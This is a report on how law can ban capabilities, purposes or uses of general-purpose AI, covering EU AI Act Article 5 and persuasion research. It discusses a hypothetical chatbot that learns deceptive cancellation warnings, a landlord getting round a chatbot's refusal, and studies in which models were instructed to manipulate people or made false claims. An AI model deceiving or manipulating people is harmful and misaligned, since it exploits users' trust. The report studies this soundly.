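# Banning capabilities versus banning uses for general-purpose AI models

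## What it means to ban a capability, a purpose or a use

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many distinct kinds of work competently and that companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. A legislator who wants to prevent a harm that such a model can help cause has to decide exactly what the law forbids, which is harder than it would be for a machine with one function.

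Suppose a company offers a general-purpose chatbot. A teacher asks it for a lesson on fractions. A salesman asks it for a script that exploits an elderly customer's fear of becoming a burden to her children. A landlord pastes in forty applications, along with what the applicants have posted online, and asks it to rank them as tenants. The same model produces all three, though the company never designed or advertised it for the script or the ranking.

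A parliament that objects to the script and the ranking could pass a *capability ban*, which would forbid the chatbot because it can produce them. A *purpose ban* would forbid making or supplying a chatbot in order to produce them, which the company in this story did not do. A *use ban* would forbid what the salesman and the landlord did, without restricting the company. A *safeguard condition* would let the company sell the chatbot only if adequate measures stop it from producing such scripts and rankings. The capability ban is the one that could also prevent the fractions lesson, because the skill of fitting an explanation to a particular child may be hard to separate from the skill of fitting a pitch to a particular customer.

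### Models, systems and the firms behind them

Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024 that the EU amended in July 2026. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into a variety of downstream products. Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI *system* is one that is built on such a model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes".

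Both definitions depend on capability, so the EU already sorts models by what they can do. But the think tank Future of Privacy Forum stresses in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the prohibitions in Article 5 apply to practices and leave the technology itself lawful.

The model is the trained network, which has the skills. The system is the whole product that people use, which adds to the model a chat window, standing instructions that the user may not see, filters and perhaps a search tool. A school publisher could put the chatbot's model inside a maths tutor that answers only maths questions. The tutor would not rank tenants, though the model still could. A company can therefore comply with a rule about systems by changing the product around the model, while a rule about models applies to the network itself. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the Article 5 prohibitions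 to general-purpose systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that they address systems rather than models.

EU law also distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or model (or has one developed) and supplies it under its own name, from the *deployer*, who uses a system under its own authority. A landlord who uses a chatbot to choose tenants for a letting business is a deployer. Someone who uses the same chatbot at home to choose between prospective flatmates is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. A start-up that builds a tenant-screening service on another firm's model becomes the provider of that service.

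Here, a *capability* is anything someone can get a model to do with some input, tool or further training, whether or not the model normally does it. A *latent capability* is one that nobody designed or advertised and that appears only when someone asks for it or draws it out, such as the tenant ranking. Latent capabilities fit poorly with the Act's concept of "intended purpose", because Article 3(12) bases that purpose on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and an inspector could read all of these without learning anything about the ranking. The Act partly addresses this problem with the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

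### Four forms of rule

| Rule | Whom it binds | When the breach occurs | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ban: no system that is able to do X | Whoever makes or supplies the system | When a system with the ability exists or goes on sale, even if nobody has used it for X | Tests that bring the ability out |
| Purpose ban: no making or supplying a system for X | The maker or supplier | At the making or the supply | Intent, or objective signs such as design and marketing |
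| Use ban: no doing X with a system | The person or firm that does X | At the act | Logs, messages, the resulting decision, witnesses |
| Safeguard condition: no supplying a system able to cause X unless adequate measures prevent it | The supplier | At supply without those measures | Tests of the ability and of the measures |

A capability ban acts earliest, which makes it attractive where a single use could be catastrophic, but its breadth is a drawback. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that general-purpose systems lack a common purpose, so the features they share tend to be technical ones, such as model size and computing power, which do not correspond to any particular application of concern. The paper recommends regulating applications and impacts instead. This objection seems right about rules that use size as a proxy for danger, but it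 has less force against a rule that names one ability and requires a test for it.

Purpose bans are difficult to enforce because a firm's purpose can be hard to prove. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, for example, forbids putting an AI system into service "for this specific purpose", which is inferring people's emotions at work or in education. A firm that sells a camera for spotting bored employees would struggle to deny that purpose, but a firm whose general chatbot happens to be good at guessing moods from photographs can cite its own documents as evidence of a different one. Because the firm writes those documents, a rule that relied on them alone would be easy to evade. This is why there is interest in other evidence, such as what the designers optimised for and which customers the sales staff approached.

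Article 5(1)(h) is about the purest use ban in the Act. It forbids police from using live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public spaces, except for a few purposes such as searching for a missing person. It does not restrict the sale of the software. Police who rely on an exception need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, which in an emergency they may request up to 24 hours late, and they must notify two regulators of each use. These requirements produce evidence that regulators can check. A landlord who uses a model to choose tenants doesn't have to seek authorisation or notify anyone, so enforcing a use ban against him depends on a rejected tenant suspecting something or an inspector asking for his files.

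The safeguard condition is the newest of the four in the AI Act. The EU adopted one in July 2026 for systems that can make sexual images of real people without their consent. It lets useful products stay legal, but someone has to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a different classification, dividing prohibitions into those on capabilities, uses and outcomes. An outcome prohibition targets a harmful result regardless of design or intent. Capability prohibitions call for evaluation in advance, use prohibitions for enforcement against conduct, and outcome prohibitions for incident reporting and liability. The classification has no separate category for purpose bans or safeguard conditions, which are important for general-purpose models because both bind the supplier without banning the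 capability itself. The outcome category is still useful because a statute can make harm a required element of any of the four forms. The EU's ban on manipulation, for example, requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

Statutes also combine these forms. Most points of Article 5 forbid placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so the same prohibition may depend on purpose for the provider and on conduct for the deployer.

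### Chemicals, video recorders and lock-breaking tools

Lawmakers faced this problem earlier with chemicals that factories need and armies have used to kill. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), first defines a toxic chemical by capability, as any chemical whose action on life processes "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm". This definition covers many ordinary industrial chemicals. The treaty then counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or domestic policing. Nobody has to identify a planned attack to show that a chemical is a weapon, because the lack of a permitted purpose is enough.

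The treaty uses a purpose test rather than just a list of forbidden substances, so it covers chemicals that nobody has developed yet, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. Because intent is hard to inspect, the treaty also requires that the types and quantities of a chemical fit the purpose its holder gives. The OPCW calls this the principle of consistency in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. A laboratory researching antidotes could justify holding a few grams of nerve agent, but not a warehouse full. In addition to the purpose test, the treaty has three schedules, which list chemicals for inspectors to verify. The criteria for the first schedule, in the OPCW's 2019 edition of the lists, include past use as a chemical weapon and a high potential for such use.

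Chlorine is a hard case for this approach. It is very widely used in industry, and attackers have recently used it as a weapon, as the OPCW notes in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. The prohibition fully covers such an attack, but the schedules don't list chlorine, and a tank of it looks the same whatever its owner plans. The legal status of tear gas also depends on its use. Police may use it domestically, but it becomes a chemical weapon when soldiers use it as a method of warfare. A general-purpose model resembles chlorine more than it resembles sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use. In one respect a model is harder to inspect than chlorine, because it has no obvious counterpart to quantity, and one copy can write a single sales script or ten million.

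American copyright law took nearly the opposite approach. In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the film companies Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because buyers used it to tape the studios' programmes. An appeals court sided with the studios, reasoning that Sony sold the recorders "for the primary purpose of reproducing television programming", virtually all of it under copyright. The Supreme Court reversed, borrowing a rule from patent law that selling a product does not make the seller liable for its buyers' infringements if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

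One such use, recording a programme at home to watch it later, was enough. Officials of sports leagues and religious broadcasters testified about programmes that viewers could lawfully tape. In its programme guide, an educational station in Los Angeles authorised some home taping for 62 of its 107 programmes. Fred Rogers, who produced the most widely carried children's programme on public television, had no objection to home taping.

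The Sony test, like a capability ban, looks at what a product can do, but it protects the seller if the product has enough lawful uses. The court declined to settle how much lawful use is enough, which left room for argument about specialised devices. There is little to argue about with a general-purpose model, because the chatbot can write lessons on fractions, and that is probably enough to pass the test.

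A seller can still be liable if it encourages infringement. The Supreme Court held this in *Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software that its distributor had marketed to users of Napster, an earlier service full of pirated music. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the court limited this kind of liability to firms that induce infringement or sell a service tailored to it. Cox, an internet provider, had received 163,148 notices of apparent piracy on its network in about two years and, according to the music companies, had cut off 32 subscribers for it. A jury awarded the companies a billion dollars, but the Supreme Court held that knowing about the piracy and doing too little to stop it did not make Cox liable.

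Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but not the rule. She objected that the rule would let a provider sell a connection, without liability, to a customer who explains that his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. The decision will also make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users generate, according to the Congressional Research Service in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). So American courts will not create a safeguard condition for copyright from general principles, and anyone who wants one has to ask Congress.

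Congress had already legislated about tools in 1998. Section 1201 of the US Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* forbids making or selling a tool for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and a tool falls under the ban if it meets any one of these tests:

- its maker "primarily designed or produced" it for breaking locks;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that;
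- the seller markets it for that, or knowingly works with someone who does.

The middle test hardly depends on intent, since a court can look at what the product is good for and why people buy it. The word "primarily" is hard to apply to a tool that does many things, and a general-purpose model has no primary function. Its supplier would escape the first two tests almost automatically, leaving only the marketing test.

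The ban also affects people with good reasons to use the tools. Researchers who look for flaws in a lock need the same tools as people who want to break it, so the statute has exemptions for security testing, encryption research and making programs work together. Each exemption has its own conditions, and several require a "sole purpose", which makes intent relevant again. The legal commentary *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains that, for locks that restrict copying, Congress banned the trade in tools but left the act of circumvention lawful to preserve fair use. A person entitled to make a copy may therefore be allowed to break the lock but have nowhere to buy the tools to do it.

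In the same section, Congress returned to video recorders. Starting 18 months after the law's enactment, nobody could sell a new, non-professional VHS recorder in the United States unless it conformed to a named copy-control technology. For Beta recorders, the duty would begin only once yearly sales reached 1,000. This is the easiest kind of safeguard condition to check, because the statute names the safeguard and a technician can test a recorder for it. The EU's 2026 rule on sexual images requires "reasonable and adequate" measures, which leaves much more to the judgment of whoever checks compliance.

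### Changing a model and checking it

A company that has to keep its chatbot from doing something can intervene at several points. *Data filtering* removes chosen material from the training data. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. *Refusal training* teaches a model to decline certain requests, which changes its behaviour but may leave its knowledge intact.

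The difference matters in law because a model's capabilities include whatever further training can bring out. A chatbot that declines to write the manipulative script may satisfy a safeguard condition and still violate a capability ban. The further training is usually *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an *open-weight model*, so a stranger can fine-tune it without the provider seeing, and the download does not include the filters around the provider's own product. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but Osborne Clarke's text shows that the Article 5 prohibitions still apply to them.

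*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through instructions, tools or further training. An *audit* is an independent examination of whether a system or practice meets a stated standard. An auditor's finding that a chatbot cannot write the script depends partly on how hard the auditor tried to elicit it. An auditor checking the landlord's compliance with a use ban may never test the model, but needs the landlord's correspondence, his list of applicants and some way of knowing that the list is complete.

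## The EU bans on manipulation and social scoring, applied to a general chatbot

The first three prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. Point (a) covers manipulation and deception, point (b) the exploitation of vulnerable people, and point (c) social scoring. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone who sells a general chatbot in the EU needs to know whether the bans cover everything the chatbot can do, or only what it actually does and what customers do with it.

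### Manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people

Under point (a), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's text, a regulator has to show four things:

1. The AI system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially.
3. This happens by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and the person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
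4. Somebody suffers significant harm as a result, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the guidelines' example of a subliminal technique is an image or text that flashes in a video too quickly for the viewer to notice. A text chatbot has little opportunity to do this, so a case against one would probably be about manipulation or deception.

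The word "purposefully" is harder to apply. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to stop subscribers from cancelling, and the chatbot learns that false warnings about lost data work well. Nobody at the company planned the warnings, so its lawyers would argue that the deception was not purposeful. A regulator could reply that "purposefully" modifies only "manipulative", or that training a system to prevent cancellations is enough to make the deception purposeful. The regulator seems to have the better argument, because point (a) covers distortion as an objective *or* an effect, and the mention of effects would add little if somebody always had to plan the technique.

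The third element requires comparing a person's decision with the one they would have made without the manipulation. An elderly customer who bought a funeral plan after a chatbot played on her fears might have bought one anyway. A company's logs might show that customers who got the frightening pitch bought far more often than customers who got a plain one, which is roughly how researchers measure persuasion. That would establish an average effect without identifying the customers whose decisions changed. It might still be enough, since point (a) mentions groups as well as individuals.

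The requirement of significant harm leaves a lot of ordinary selling outside the ban. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that one of the Commission's examples of a forbidden practice is a service with built-in "dark patterns" (design tricks) that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments. Remortgaging a house would presumably count as substantial, unlike a magazine subscription. The Commission also distinguishes forbidden manipulation from lawful persuasion, legitimate advertising and therapeutic uses, according to *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary by the Italian university project BioDiritto.

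Point (b) is easier to prove in some respects, because it requires neither a particular technique nor an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The system must instead exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission's examples of vulnerable people include children, older people, refugees and people in extreme poverty. A regulator still has to show that the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The elderly customer's fear of becoming a burden to her children seems to qualify as a vulnerability if it comes from her age.

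Points (a) and (b) describe an AI *system* that deploys a technique or exploits a weakness, which fits a chatbot that talks to the customer itself. If the chatbot only writes a script that the salesman reads out over the phone, the salesman is the one who deploys the technique. A regulator could argue that writing the script is part of deploying the technique, but this is a less natural reading. Consumer law may be a better way to deal with the salesman, because the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices applies whether or not a seller uses AI.

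Chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support fit the wording better, because they speak directly to the person they may harm. In its first annual review of the prohibitions, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission concluded that the most harmful self-help chatbots could fall under points (a) and (b).

### What makes a score a social score

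Point (c) requires no manipulation and no significant harm. It covers AI systems for evaluating or classifying people "over a certain period of time", on the basis of their social behaviour or their personal characteristics. The characteristics may be known, inferred or predicted, so a chatbot's guess that someone is careless counts as much as a documented fact. The score must then lead to unfavourable treatment of at least one of these kinds:

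- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originally arose;
- treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour or its gravity.

The ban on social scoring applies to private firms as well as public bodies. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law firm's summary, includes the Commission's example of unacceptable social scoring, in which an insurer uses people's spending and financial information to decide whether they can have life insurance. The Commission accepts credit scoring that complies with EU and national law. BioDiritto lists fraud detection and insurance underwriting as other practices that may be lawful, if they have a legitimate purpose, use relevant data and produce proportionate outcomes. An insurer may therefore score its applicants, and the Commission's objection seems to be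 that a person's spending has too little to do with life insurance.

It is unclear whether "over a certain period of time" in point (c) refers to the time the behaviour spans or the time spent evaluating it. A landlord can paste a year of messages into a chatbot and get a score within seconds. If point (c) covered only repeated evaluation, he could avoid it by asking once, so a regulator would have good reason to count the period the messages span.

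### Supplying a system that could manipulate or score people

Points (a) and (b) cover a system that "deploys" techniques or "exploits" vulnerabilities, and point (c) covers systems "for" evaluation whose scores lead to bad treatment. None of the three forbids a system for being "capable of" manipulation or scoring. EU legislators use such language elsewhere, as in the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI system, and the 2026 rule on sexual images lists a system's capabilities among the features that can make its supply unlawful. A chatbot that could write a cruel sales pitch, but has not done so and is unlikely to, does not fall under point (a), (b) or (c).

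The bans nevertheless apply before anyone uses the system, because they also cover placing it on the market and putting it into service. Placing on the market means first supplying the system in the EU, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that this includes access through the cloud or an API (a connection that lets other software call the system). A chatbot has not yet manipulated anyone when a company opens that access, so "deploys" must refer to how the system will behave after release. The statute does not specify how confident a regulator has to be about that future behavior.

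Points (d) to (g) include an additional limit. They cover:

- (d) predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- (e) building or expanding facial recognition databases by scraping face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- (f) inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) categorising individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, religion, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation.

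Points (d) to (g) of Article 5(1) prohibit putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose", a phrase missing from points (a) to (c). Article 3(11) already defines putting into service as supply for the system's *intended* purpose, so the extra words seem to require that the forbidden practice itself be the purpose. A company that supplies a school with a chatbot for planning lessons has not put it into service for the purpose in point (f), even if the chatbot can also guess pupils' moods. But if the company supplies a chatbot for customer service and it deceives people into renewing contracts, point (a) may still apply, because that point does not require deception to be the purpose.

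An innocent purpose therefore protects a provider less under points (a) to (c), but the difference is smaller than it appears because the limiting words apply only to putting a system into service. A company that sells a general chatbot also places it on the market, and none of the seven points applies the limiting words to that. Under a literal reading, a company could supply the mood-guessing chatbot to the school for lesson planning but might be forbidden to put the same chatbot on sale. A court could avoid this odd result by finding a purpose requirement elsewhere in the text, since point (f) refers to AI systems "to infer" emotions.

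The same approach could help a provider under point (c), because the provider could argue that a general chatbot is not a system *for* classifying people. That argument would be weaker if the chatbot came with a template for ranking tenants. Points (a) and (b) contain no similar wording for a provider to rely on.

### What the Commission expects of providers and deployers

The European Commission approved its guidelines as a draft on 4 February 2025. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) deferred formal adoption until all the language versions were available, which took until July. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final word on what Article 5 means.

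Paragraph 40 applies the prohibitions to general-purpose systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers must not release such a system if it is "reasonably likely" to behave, or be used, in a way that Article 5 prohibits. A company can breach this standard without intending the prohibited result, so it is stricter than a purpose ban. It is more lenient than a capability ban, because it allows a company to sell a system that can produce the result but is unlikely to.

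In *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), the law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that providers should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as technical barriers, user controls and restrictions on use. Their terms should clearly exclude prohibited practices, and their instructions should explain those practices and how to oversee the system. Their duty to comply continues after release. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch adds that providers should monitor deployers in some cases and react when they learn of a prohibited use. For example, a chatbot company might train its model to decline requests to rate people's trustworthiness from their private lives, and suspend a business customer that keeps making them.

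A deployer must not use a system for a prohibited purpose or bypass its safeguards. The Commission describes the deployer's authority over a system as responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used. So if an employee of a letting agency types the prompt, the agency is the deployer. On datenrecht.ch's reading, "use" includes even unforeseeable misuse, so the agency could not defend itself by arguing that its idea was unusual. Where provider and deployer both have duties, the Commission would divide them proportionately, according to who is best placed to prevent the harm.

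"Reasonably likely" is difficult to apply to a chatbot with a very large number of users, because at least one of them will almost certainly ask for a manipulative sales pitch on any given day. If one such request were enough, every general chatbot would be unlawful. The Commission evidently does not intend this, since it explains how to supply a general chatbot properly. The test presumably depends on how readily the chatbot complies and how common the prohibited use is. Providers and regulators would then need to know both figures.

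In practice, the Commission has added a safeguard condition to bans whose wording does not mention safeguards. This is a sensible way to treat products with many lawful uses, but its legal basis is uncertain. A provider fined for weak filters could argue in court that the guidelines are not binding, and that in July 2026 the EU wrote an explicit safeguard condition for sexual images but left points (a) to (c) unchanged. The regulator's best answer would be that points (a) to (c) already prohibit supply, and that filters are only evidence of whether a system will manipulate people once it is on sale.

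### A landlord asks for a reliability score

Suppose a landlord with forty flats has a year of messages from his tenants about rent, repairs and noise. He pastes them into a general chatbot and asks it to rate each tenant's reliability from 1 to 10. If the phrase "over a certain period of time" in the social scoring ban covers the year the messages span, whether the ban applies depends mostly on what he adds to the data and what he does with the score.

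| Data | Consequence | Likely result under point (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about the tenancy | None: he reads the scores and closes the window | Lawful, because nobody gets worse treatment |
| The same messages and the rent records | He does not renew the lease of a tenant who paid late nine times | Probably lawful: the context is the same and the response is proportionate |
| The same messages | He does not renew the lease of a tenant who reported mould six times | Probably unlawful: the treatment is unjustified |
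| The same messages and tenants' posts about their holidays and politics | He demands a larger deposit from tenants with low scores | Probably unlawful: the posts come from an unrelated context, and the treatment may also be unjustified |
| Messages about the tenancy | He passes a low score to a tenant's employer, who denies her a promotion | Probably unlawful: the treatment is in an unrelated context |

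The late payer and the tenant with mould might both score 4 out of 10. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which refusal was probably lawful and which was probably not. An inspector would need to know what the landlord gave the chatbot, why the scores were low and what he did afterwards.

The landlord may not know why a score is low either. Suppose the chatbot marks a tenant down because she writes in clumsy English, inferring that she is disorganised. He sees only the score and declines to renew her lease. Point (c) does not require him to understand the score or to intend to treat her unjustly. If she lost the flat because of her clumsy English, her treatment was unjustified whether or not he knew the reason.

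Point (c) describes a score "leading to" unfavourable treatment, so on the most natural reading the practice becomes unlawful when that treatment occurs. A regulator might argue that the breach begins earlier, when the landlord asks for scores to decide whose lease to renew, but the case would be weak if no lease had yet come up for renewal.

The landlord is liable as the deployer in all three unlawful cases. He is probably liable even where the employer denies the promotion, because point (c) requires that the score lead to unfavourable treatment but does not specify who must carry it out. The employer did not use the chatbot, so a case against the employer would more likely rest on employment or data protection law. If the landlord gets around the chatbot's refusal to rate the tenants, he has also bypassed a safeguard, which the Commission tells deployers not to do.

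The chatbot's provider is in a better position. If its terms exclude social scoring, its system resists obvious requests for it and it acts on reports of misuse, it has done most of what the Commission expects. Its legal risk would be greater if it knew that landlords were using the chatbot this way and did nothing. A start-up that builds a tenant-rating service on the same model would face much more risk, because its product is designed to evaluate people. If it advertises the use of social media posts to decide on tenancies, a regulator could act when the service goes on sale, before any landlord uses it. The firm that supplies only the underlying model is further removed from the ban, because the Commission's guidelines address systems rather than models.

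A pure capability ban, by contrast, would forbid any chatbot that can read a person's messages over time and rate that person. A teacher uses this ability to assess a pupil's progress from a term of homework. A housing charity could use it to find tenants who are falling behind on rent and offer them help. To comply, the provider would have to remove the model's ability to summarise and compare what people write, or stop selling the model.

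Forbidding only the capability for *unjustified* scoring would not avoid this. Whether a refusal to renew a lease is justified, or whether data about holidays is related to a tenancy, depends on the landlord, the tenant and the origin of the data, not on the model. A tester could show that a chatbot rates people on request, and even that it marks them down for poor spelling, but no test of the model alone could show that anyone had suffered the treatment that point (c) forbids.

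Even the lawful version of the landlord's practice may leave few records. The AI Act classes most systems that fall under an exception to Article 5 as "high-risk" and will require their makers and users to keep logs. Organisations that responded to a European Commission consultation in 2025 objected that the high-risk list does not clearly cover tenant screening. In its 2026 review, the Commission promised to monitor that part of the list. Until the list is clearer, a landlord who uses a chatbot to compare late payers might have no duty under the Act to keep the conversation.

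### Enforcement so far

Regulators had announced no enforcement of the Article 5 bans by early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This is partly because the rules took effect in stages. The Future of Privacy Forum says the bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025, and datenrecht.ch gives the same date for sanctions, but according to the Commission's review, the rules on enforcement apply only from 2 August 2026. The dates most likely differ because the provisions on fines took effect a year before those on how authorities supervise and investigate.

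Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing the authorities. By March 2026 only eight national points of contact appeared on the official list, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). In May 2026 the Commission reported that countries were still designating their authorities. Ireland's bill of February 2026 would divide enforcement of the prohibitions among several existing bodies, including the central bank for financial services and the Workplace Relations Commission for employment. It would give the data protection regulator "certain parts" without specifying which, so a tenant who suspected social scoring could not tell from the draft where to complain.

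A tenant who lost her flat may not have to wait for a regulator. Recital 179 of the Act, which *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) quotes, anticipates that the bans will affect "other procedures, such as in civil law", before public enforcement is fully in place, so she might raise Article 5 in a dispute with her landlord. Data protection law is better established. Authorities have already used it against some of the practices that Article 5 now forbids, and courts have applied its limits on automated decisions to credit scoring.

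For its 2026 review, the Commission asked EU governments whether the list of prohibitions needed changing. Most saw no need, explaining that they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked. One government suggested banning AI systems *intended* to develop or distribute malware, which would be another ban based on purpose, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough. The Commission also consulted an OECD database of 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Most entries came from media coverage, and the summaries were often too short for the Commission to classify the incidents.

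## Experiments that measure how well models persuade and manipulate

The EU's ban on manipulation covers what a system does or is likely to do. A law against systems *capable* of manipulation would need a test to distinguish them from other systems. The closest thing to such a test is an experiment in which people talk to a chatbot and researchers measure how much their opinions or choices change. Some of these experiments have had tens of thousands of participants, and AI companies use smaller ones when they decide whether a model is safe to release.

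### How far a chatbot can move people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers calculated the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

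The average effect was 9.4 percentage points, about enough to move someone from 50 to 59. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its effect remained.

It is hard to tell whether 9.4 points is a lot without knowing what a person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders arguing for the same UK policies in text chats.

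| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. As coaching, 43 of them also practised against the AI and looked up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, the AI's estimated effect averaged 13.9 points in the two experiments with debaters, and no individual persuader in them had a higher one.

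The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude by about 21p.

These effects mostly faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about sales, because a customer only has to stay convinced until the sale is made.

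### The skills that teaching and manipulation share

Good teachers and good manipulators both give clear arguments, work out what the listener believes and adapt their tone to suit. If these skills are what make a chatbot persuasive, a persuasion score cannot isolate what lawmakers want to forbid.

The experiments mostly support this argument. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

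The 2026 experiments suggest the same. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants also felt they learned less from the slower version. A company could therefore lower its chatbot's persuasion score by making it slow and terse, but this would probably also make it a worse tutor.

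The evidence that modelling the listener matters is weaker. In the 2025 experiments, giving the models information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for the initial opinion, increased their persuasive effect by only 0.4 points on average. Tailoring may matter more in a sales pitch that plays on a private fear, which these political conversations did not test. The main skill they measured was producing many relevant claims quickly, which is useful for nearly everything people want from a chatbot.

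Training can strengthen this skill without making the model any larger. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Such methods increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimated a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. A rule that used size as a proxy for persuasiveness would therefore miss some of the most persuasive systems.

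If the most persuasive models persuaded people by lying, regulators could use persuasion scores to detect deception. There is some sign that they do. Fact-checking of 466,769 claims found 81% of them accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

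But false claims do not seem to persuade people more than true ones do. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly linked to persuasion. A model that persuades people with true claims could therefore get the same score as one that uses false claims. Participants' complaints would not distinguish the two models either, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied.

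### Scoring the technique separately

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have tried to look for manipulative techniques directly instead of relying on persuasion scores. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) compares a chatbot that gives people facts for a well-informed health decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful decision.

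The DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented dietary supplements. They could then act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. A third of them read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the team had given a hidden goal. The team instructed it to use manipulative techniques with half of these participants and not to deceive or invent misinformation with the other half.

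To measure technique, another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight warning signs:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
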